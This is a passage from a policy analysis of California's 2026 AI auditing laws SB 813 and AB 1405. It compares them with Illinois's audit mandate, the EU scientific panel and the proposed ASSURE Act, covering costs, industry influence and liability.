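New legislation is the best-documented way that optional review could become necessary. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described several proposals besides the plans Newsom announced in November. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315, which would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to use a licensed IVO twice a year.

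Both proposals would exempt small developers. Even a developer just over the Illinois threshold would spend less than 0.08% of its revenue on a $400,000 audit, so the requirement would hardly discourage a company from growing.

Laws that regulate a product could reach much smaller companies. In July, California legislators were also considering AB 2023 and SB 1119, which would require operators of companion chatbots to get annual independent audits. The committee's account of the two bills includes no revenue threshold. Even a $100,000 audit would cost a chatbot startup with $2 million in sales 5% of its revenue.

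A broad audit mandate is not inevitable. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of large developers, but legislators removed that requirement, and they also removed the audit provisions of SB 243 and SB 503. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and what rules they must follow. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply part of that framework. They impose no direct costs on small developers, but they make it easier for legislators to pass a mandate that would impose such costs.

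### Provisions that could lower the cost

SB 813 has two provisions meant to prevent duplicate work, and both apply only "to the extent practicable." The agency must align its procedures and criteria with existing audit standards. It must also accept reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they meet the requirements of SB 813, according to the text on GovBuddy.

The second provision may help developers less than it seems to. It covers the requirements of its section, which now apply to IVOs, not developers. Legislators drafted the provision before they removed the standards commission from the bill. As enacted, it may most directly help an organization applying to become an IVO, which could reuse an outside assessment of its own methods.

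Developers could still benefit indirectly. If the agency identifies standards that other states also accept, a developer could use one audit in both California and Illinois. This would help large developers most, because they are the most likely to have an earlier audit to reuse. A small developer would gain more from standard methods that let a reviewer use the same tests and checklists for many clients.

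The trade association TechNet doubted that states would agree on such standards. It cited different proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face conflicting sets of "best practices." TechNet was objecting to the July version of SB 813, but its concern still matters for small developers because each additional set of rules adds fixed costs.

AB 1405 might save money for a developer that already uses an accounting firm. Because of the exemption for licensed accountants, the firm that examines the developer's data security might be able to add an AI audit at a modest extra cost.

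A small developer's cheapest option is to have its own staff check its controls, but AB 1405 leaves some doubt about whether they could do so without registering. From 2029, no unregistered person may "conduct a covered AI audit", and the definition of a covered audit on CalMatters is not limited to work for someone else, so a literal reading could ban in-house audits by unregistered staff. Legislators probably didn't intend this, because AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system for another party. The agency could remove the doubt by regulation.

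### Registration fees and the supply of auditors

Auditors will also have fixed costs, which they may pass on to developers. The agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the registry dates from August 2025, when the Senate Appropriations Committee was analyzing an earlier draft. If fees paid for all of it and every auditor paid the same amount, the annual fee would depend heavily on how many registered:

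| Registered auditors | Annual fee per auditor |
|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 to $20,000 |

If there were only 50 auditors, a small audit firm that did ten audits a year would have to add $10,000 to $20,000 to the price of each, while a large accounting firm that did 200 would add $500 to $1,000. Some small firms might leave the market, and the agency would then have to spread its costs over the remaining auditors. Small developers would probably suffer most, since small audit firms are the most likely to want their business.

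The agency can avoid this outcome. AB 1405 caps the fees but sets no minimum, so the state could pay part of the cost. The bill also does not require every auditor to pay the same amount, so the agency could probably charge small firms less. SB 813 sets no fee for designation as an IVO.

Even without high fees, auditors may be scarce. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee. If only a few firms register by 2029, large developers could reserve most of those firms' time, and small developers would then wait longer or pay more.

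Sarbanes-Oxley shows that regulation can drive auditors out of a market, but losing them isn't always harmful. DeFond and Lennox's *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients each left the market after the act passed. They had been of lower quality than the auditors that stayed, judging by outside inspections and compliance with the new rules. Their former clients then got better audits from their successors, who were more likely to warn when a company might not survive.

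California may not get the same benefit. Sarbanes-Oxley created a board that inspects auditors, and DeFond and Lennox credit those inspections with improving audit quality. AB 1405 has no such inspections, so a high flat fee would push out the auditors with the fewest clients, including careful specialists. Careless firms that could afford the fee would stay in business.

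## Do large developers gain influence over the standards or protection in court?

SB 813 could favor large developers in two ways. It guarantees engineers from AI companies a place in the groups that advise the agency, although the engineers only give advice. It also lets a developer point to an audit when someone sues over harm, a protection far weaker than the one in the bill's first AI draft.

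### Who advises the agency

The agency must convene working groups to advise it on identifying standards and writing the requirements for IVOs. The text on GovBuddy guarantees places to engineers from competing AI companies and to AI safety experts. It does not require the safety experts to be independent, so they could also work for AI companies. The agency may add anyone else, such as a consumer advocate or the founder of a startup.

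Outside the working groups, the agency "shall consult as appropriate with any of" a list of parties that includes AI auditors, IVOs, universities, standards organizations, other government bodies, companies that develop or use AI (including startups), and consumer, labor and civil society groups. Because of the words "as appropriate" and "any of", the agency can choose whom to consult, and a union or a startup probably couldn't insist on a meeting.

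The July 2026 version gave some of these groups firmer rights by reserving seats for them on a proposed standards commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have had seven members: one from an AI business with more than 100 workers, one from an AI business with fewer than 100, an accountant, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the Attorney General or a deputy. When legislators removed the commission in August, small companies, workers and civil society lost their reserved seats.

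AI companies now have a larger share of the guaranteed places, but they have less to gain from them because the commission would also have written safety standards for AI systems.

### Could developers capture the process?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. It can happen without bribery. Companies understand their products better than officials do, can pay people to attend every meeting, and have more at stake than any single member of the public. Officials who depend on companies for information may gradually adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable.

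Suppose engineers from the three largest developers propose that an IVO must already have tested at least two frontier models. Only a few companies can grant deep access to such models, so those companies would effectively decide who could qualify, even though the requirement sounds sensible. A skilled newcomer that was critical of them might never get the experience it needed.

In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software trade association, complained that the bill did not require applicants to show "a minimum level of experience conducting AI assessments". BSA had good reason to object, since a state designation could make an incompetent reviewer look credible to customers and courts. An experience requirement could improve the quality of reviews, but it could also give large developers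 more control over who performs them. Established auditors might also welcome the requirement because it would keep out new competitors.

SB 813 has some protection against capture. The engineers must come from rival companies, so if one proposed a rule that suited only OpenAI's methods, an engineer from Google would have reason to object. Rivalry helps less when all the large developers want the same thing, such as reviews with a narrow scope. The agency also makes the final decision on the engineers' proposals. If its report to the Legislature on the working groups describes the proposals in enough detail, outsiders can check how many the agency adopted.

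Public comment would be another safeguard. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give notice of new rules and consider comments on them. The enacted law doesn't mention that act either, but it contains no exemption from it, so the agency will probably have to take comments before it adopts binding criteria. Small developers and consumer groups could then object in writing even if they weren't in a working group.

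The drafting history shows a shift toward what the industry wanted. The first AI version of SB 813 favored certifiers independent of the AI industry. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that "industry perspectives may be underrepresented", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Chamber had a similar concern. The final law guarantees a role for AI companies' engineers. That doesn't prove the trade groups caused the change, and officials need technical advice from people who build these systems.

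### Regulatory markets and Fathom

SB 813 grew out of "regulatory markets" for AI, an idea proposed in 2019 by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed to deliver the results.

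Fathom, SB 813's original sponsor, supports a similar model. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, the enacted law neither requires companies to buy oversight nor sets a result that reviewers must achieve. Without a required result, competition may reward lenient reviewers, as the Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April 2025.

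Fathom may have had its own interest in the bill. The committee described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming" a certifier. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified and that it was one of them. At that stage, the bill would have required the Attorney General to appoint at least one certifier. Three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, questioned whether any organization except Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could meet the requirements. The final law does not guarantee Fathom a role, because the agency writes the criteria and need not designate anyone.

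### One lawsuit under successive drafts

As introduced, SB 813 would have changed how long occupational therapists keep patient records, according to the digests on CalMatters. Legislators replaced that text with the AI proposal in March 2025. The first AI version was also voluntary, so it offered companies protection from lawsuits to persuade them to take part.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to suggest drug doses. The model suggests ten times the correct dose for a child, a nurse gives it, and the child suffers permanent harm. The family sues the developer for releasing the model without testing it on children's doses. Under ordinary negligence law, the family has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

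Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the developer would have a complete defense against the family's lawsuit if it could show that a private certifier, which the bill called a multistakeholder regulatory organization, had certified the model before the injury. Emails proving that managers had skipped the tests to meet a deadline would not help the family unless skipping them amounted to intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and thought it would also protect businesses that used the model, so the family probably couldn't win against the hospital either.

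In April 2025, Senator McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the defense to a rebuttable presumption. Under this version, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the family can overcome that assumption with contrary evidence, such as the emails. The hospital gets no protection. The presumption may have helped the developer less than it sounds, because a family claiming negligence must prove carelessness anyway.

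McNerney's January 2026 version replaced the presumption and the Attorney General's certifiers with the standards commission and IVOs. It contained no special rule, so the case would follow ordinary law.

The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in a sentence added by Assembly committee amendments in July 2026. The developer can tell the jury that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, and the family can answer that the auditor never looked at children's doses. The jury decides how much the audit matters, and the family can still win.

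### What the final clause is worth

The final clause may change little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. The clause mainly makes it harder for the other side to argue that an audit is irrelevant.

The clause is loosely worded, though. The July version referred to an audit "on the system or model" using a standard "published" under the law. The enacted version drops the first phrase and changes "published" to "identified". A developer might therefore try to rely on an audit of its general controls, or even of another model, though a jury would have little reason to give an audit of another model much weight. The clause also covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found, but a developer that relied on a critical report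 would give the family a list of the developer's own failures.

The word "identified" causes a bigger problem because, as the Business Software Alliance pointed out, the bill doesn't establish who identifies a standard or how. Elsewhere, the law directs the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards, including those written by AI companies. On a literal reading, a large developer's own testing standard might qualify as soon as the agency considered it, and an audit against that standard could then help the developer in court. A judge would more likely require some sign that the agency had approved the standard. The agency could remove the doubt by publishing a list of identified standards.

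A developer without an audit could be worse off in court. BSA warned that companies might feel pressure to buy audits "defensively", and asked legislators to prevent courts from treating the lack of an audit as independent proof of negligence. The enacted law doesn't make developers liable solely for failing to follow a standard, but it doesn't address the lack of an audit. In the hospital case, the family's lawyer could ask why the developer had never hired an auditor when its competitors had. A small developer that couldn't afford an auditor might struggle to answer.

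Large developers can also use the same audit in more lawsuits. Suppose an audit costs $400,000 and lowers the chance of losing a $2 million claim from 50% to 45%. It would save the developer an average of $100,000 per claim, so four claims would cover its cost. On average, a developer facing 40 such claims would come out $3.6 million ahead, while one facing a single claim would lose $300,000. A small developer might still buy the audit if one defeat could bankrupt it. This example assumes that audits influence juries, and no one has yet tested the clause in court.

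### Who supported and opposed the bills

The weight of a certificate or audit in court fell sharply between 2025 and 2026, and the bill's recorded supporters and opponents changed too.

| Version of SB 813 | Weight of a certificate or audit in court | Supporters included | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defense | Fathom, 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Consumer Attorneys of California |
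| January 2026 | No special rule | Fathom, 21 individuals | The same three groups, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| July 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive, in proposed amendments | Fathom, Omidyar Network, Children Now | TechNet; the Chamber unless amended |
| Final text | Relevant but not conclusive | Fathom, Anthropic, OpenAI | BSA |

Early supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, who signed a letter calling the 2025 version the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", according to Content Engine LLC's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. Among the opponents, the Consumer Attorneys objected to the protection from lawsuits, while the Chamber thought that the bill was unclear and left industry out. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed the Consumer Attorneys as opponents in January 2026, but the Assembly committee's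 July list did not include them.

The Chamber's main complaint in July was that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. Removing the commission addressed that complaint.

BSA still opposed the bill after that change. Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026) said that SB 813 and AB 1405 "put the cart before the horse". BSA argued that California was designating reviewers before deciding which AI systems needed review, and that the state should rely on international standards bodies, which had already published more than 20 AI standards.

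In 2025, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) first responded to AB 1405 with a letter of concern about the young industry and the cost of audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill had no registered opponents at the time. By August, BSA opposed it, as its *BSA Letter to California's Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025) shows. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups also opposed the bill that year, largely because AI auditing lacked professional standards.

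Anthropic endorsed both 2026 bills in August, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI endorsed them on September 9, ten days after the Legislature had approved the final text, so its endorsement could not have affected the wording. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company was now supporting four California bills, including some it had not previously endorsed, and that it had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. BSA, a trade association that counts OpenAI as a member, had opposed both 2026 bills.

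### Does company support show company advantage?

Gizmodo implied that the companies' approval of the laws is evidence that the laws benefit them. That evidence is weaker if the companies also often endorse laws that give them no advantage. Suppose someone thinks a law has a 50% chance of favoring a company. If the company would endorse 80% of the laws that favor it and 60% of those that don't, its endorsement raises that chance only to 57%.

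Legal protection doesn't seem to explain the support well. The 2025 version offered developers far more protection, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters, and several industry groups opposed it. The companies and groups may have disliked other parts of the bill, and a company can favor a bill without registering its support. OpenAI does seem to value limits on liability, since it backed another bill that would provide them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

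A second possibility is that the companies like SB 813 because it requires nothing of them. A developer can praise independent reviews, decline to buy one and use its endorsement of the bill to argue that stricter rules are unnecessary. This might explain OpenAI's late endorsement, but it fits Anthropic less well. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for the power to block their release. Both companies also supported the compulsory audits in the Illinois bill.

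Large developers' interests also differ. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. That dispute is hard to explain if large developers share a single plan.

People who agree with the law's aims may also stand to benefit from it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared and made the moat argument about SB 53, also said that increasingly advanced AI might make the stricter rules necessary. His company might benefit from such rules because developers would need to buy more control technology.

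For OpenAI, the best-documented explanation is that it wants national rules. In August 2025, Lehane asked California to accept federal and international frameworks as a way of complying with state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). A year later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. OpenAI hopes that states will adopt similar safeguards and that Congress will then turn them into national law, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". If that happens, engineers who advised California on its criteria could also influence national rules.

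## How do other laws decide who reviews, who pays and what is published?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to get an independent audit every year and publish the results, but the developers will choose and pay their auditors. In the European Union, officials appoint the experts who can prompt an investigation of a model. A California bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would go further than either by having the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

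### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire outside auditors. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

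The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. These details come from the version the Senate sent to the House in May, which may differ in places from the signed act.

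Illinois's rules on payment resemble SB 813's. A developer may pay its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But Illinois doesn't register or designate auditors, so the developer makes the first judgment about who is competent. The text also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer may use the same auditor.

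Illinois gives auditors a right of access, which the California laws leave to the contract. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may let them read sensitive material only on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

A developer may have a stronger incentive to hire a lenient auditor in Illinois than in California, because in Illinois it can't skip an audit that it expects to go badly. It must also publish the report, which could help the state prove that the developer broke its own safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gujarat's polluting plants were in a similar position before the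 trial there.

### What Illinois developers must publish

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

The report must describe and explain any material departures from the act, which would probably include safety tests that the developer promised but skipped. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details would help outsiders notice if an auditor never seems to find problems.

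The developer decides what to redact, but it must justify the redactions on the same grounds as in SB 53, which include trade secrets and security but not embarrassment.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. The text gives them access to the report on request, but "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the text doesn't specify how.

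Mandatory publication also makes it harder for a developer to commission several reviews and release only the best. The developer could still hire someone for a private trial audit, fix the problems and then bring in the official auditor. That would often be good, but the public would never learn about the original problems.

Californians may learn more from the Illinois act than from SB 813 or AB 1405 about whether a California developer keeps its safety promises. Anyone in California will be able to read the Illinois reports online. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois act's main duties closely track those in SB 53, and the two laws should cover mostly the same large developers.

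### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act provides for a panel of experts who advise on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Act requires the experts to be independent of AI providers. The panel began work on June 1, 2026 with 60 members. According to TNW, at least 80% must come from the EU or associated European countries such as Norway, and no country may have more than three.

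The panel's strongest power is to send the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a *qualified alert* if its members conclude that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. An IVO in California isn't backed by a regulator with these powers, and SB 813 doesn't oblige anyone to act if the IVO finds a serious danger.

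A developer can't choose the panel's members or keep an alert from reaching the Commission. But the panel raises concerns about particular models and doesn't check every developer each year. Its members would also find it much harder to notice dangers in a model that a company keeps for its own staff than in one that anyone can use.

Public appointment also leaves open who would pay for the computing power, as TNW noted.

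### Newsom's September order

Nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom issued an executive order that sped them up and asked for advice on compulsory reviews. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It must start its main work under AB 1405 by December 1, 2027, thirteen months early. The order doesn't change when the ban on unregistered auditors begins, so auditors should now have about a year to register first. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could relax the order's deadlines, but not the statutory ones.

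The order also told the agency to consult national experts and advise on several possible changes to state law by November 16. They included:

- placing designated IVOs inside the labs of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works

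Any of these could bring designated IVOs customers who are required to hire one. The proposal on verifying documents also referred to standards that an IVO "determined to be adequate", so if developers could choose their IVO, they could pick the one with the easiest standards.

The recommendations that the Governor of California published on November 18 moved away from that idea. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The published list doesn't specify who would choose or pay the testers.

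### The ASSURE Act

Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, described it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and reported that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the Attorney General is a co-sponsor. That support gives the bill a serious chance of passing, but legislators can still change it, as they did SB 813.

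The ASSURE Act would have the state choose the evaluators for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), calls them "state-assigned embedded evaluators". But Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own assessors under their agreements with METR and others.

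The summary leaves out who would pay the evaluators and who would see their findings. Who pays matters less if the state assigns evaluators, because a developer can't reward a lenient one with another contract. But if developers paid directly and could negotiate the fee, they might still pressure evaluators by paying late or disputing the bill. Paying evaluators from a state-controlled fund would avoid this.

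The bill would also make developers report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it. An evaluator who found an urgent danger might therefore be able to alert an official with the power to act on it.

### How the four systems compare

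| | California's 2026 laws | Illinois act | EU scientific panel | ASSURE Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have a review? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not routinely, but an alert can lead to an investigation | Yes, by evaluators inside the company |
| Who selects the reviewer? | The developer | The developer | Officials appoint the panel | The state |
| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The developer | Unsettled for computing costs | Not specified in the author's summary |
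| Who sees the findings? | The developer, unless someone releases them | The public and state officials, with redactions | The Commission receives alerts | Not specified in the author's summary |
| Which developers does it cover? | Any that want a review | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on research and development |

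### Taking the choice of reviewer away from developers

Having the state assign reviewers, as in the ASSURE Act, is the most direct answer to the complaint that developers pick and pay their reviewers. It would also ease the pressure METR felt at OpenAI to protect investigators' future access, because an evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't need an invitation. The evaluator would still need employees to cooperate.

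If the state placed six evaluators at each of eight developers, matching the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $19.2 million a year, excluding computing power. That is about two to four times the agency's estimate for running the auditor registry.

Taxpayers might not have to cover the cost. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of what it costs the state to administer its act. California could put a similar charge into a common fund, so that no developer paid its own evaluators. If every developer paid the same amount, the smaller companies covered would pay a larger share of their budgets. In the example, $2.4 million per developer is 2.4% of a $100 million research budget but only 0.024% of a $10 billion one. A charge based on spending would avoid that.

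Expertise may be harder to find than money. State officials would have to judge which of the few available evaluators were competent, in a young profession that has not settled its own rules. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

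A state can have its own reasons to be lenient with developers. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and a governor might not want to drive them away. Randomly assigning evaluators from a list of qualified ones, as Gujarat adopted for its pollution auditors, would give officials less opportunity to choose one who favors developers.

### Publishing the findings without helping attackers

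Illinois's law most clearly addresses the complaint about secrecy because it requires developers to publish the audit. The main danger is that a report could reveal a weakness before the developer fixes it.

The Illinois text doesn't let a developer postpone the whole report. A developer that needs three months to fix a flaw must redact the relevant passage and publish the rest within 30 days. The text also doesn't require the developer to restore the passage after the repair. Such a requirement would eventually give the public the finding and would discourage developers from redacting flaws they had no plans to fix.

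Publication could also make auditors more cautious. They may write more vaguely if they know reporters and lawyers will read their reports. The requirement to state plainly whether the developer has "substantially complied" limits this vagueness, though "substantially" leaves room for a generous reading.

### Exempting small developers

Size thresholds address the worry that reviews will cost small companies too much. Illinois measures size by revenue, while the ASSURE Act would measure it by spending on frontier AI. An investor-funded startup with $20 million in sales that spent $150 million a year on frontier models would avoid the Illinois audit but would get state evaluators under the ASSURE Act. A retailer with billions in sales and a $60 million AI project would face the Illinois audit if its model exceeded the computing threshold, but would not get state evaluators under the ASSURE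 Act.

Spending is probably the better measure for finding companies that can build dangerous models and afford to have them checked. But it's easier to dispute, because a company has to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier research spending.

Either threshold leaves some systems unreviewed. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by adapting one that a larger developer had released. In Illinois, frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need an auditor, but they must still publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the ASSURE Act would extend its basic rules to more companies by lowering SB 53's computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also noted that the act would cover more companies.

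The EU spares small firms in another way. Its panel can raise an alert about a small developer's model, but a developer that never gives cause for concern doesn't have to pay for a routine audit by the panel. The drawback is that the panel may not look at a small developer until something goes wrong.

Mowshowitz expected critics to call the ASSURE Act regulatory capture. He rejected the charge because the Act's main restrictions fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies do bear the direct costs. They could benefit if cautious customers came to prefer developers with state evaluators on site, but that advantage would be a side effect of being checked.

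### Keeping developers from setting their own standards

California's November recommendations address the worry about industry influence most directly, because the state would set the baseline standards. The governor's office named four expert advisers. Three are professors, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the regulatory markets proposal behind SB 813. The fourth is Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter. By contrast, SB 813's working groups must include engineers from AI companies.

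Much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that develop them, so state standards written at a distance from those companies could require tests that no longer reveal much. Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, seems to want companies closely involved. Speaking to United Nations officials in September, McNerney called on both nations and developers such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, according to Johnson. The EU's limits on membership have a similar drawback. They stop any one country from dominating the panel, but they also allow at most three experts from the United States, where the largest developers are.

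The Illinois act does less than SB 813 to help developers in court. It has no clause that makes an audit relevant evidence, and it preserves people's existing legal rights. A developer could still offer a favorable audit in its defense, but an injured person could also download an unfavorable one from the developer's website, which would help people with valid claims. Because Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, this would also give them another reason to look for a lenient one.
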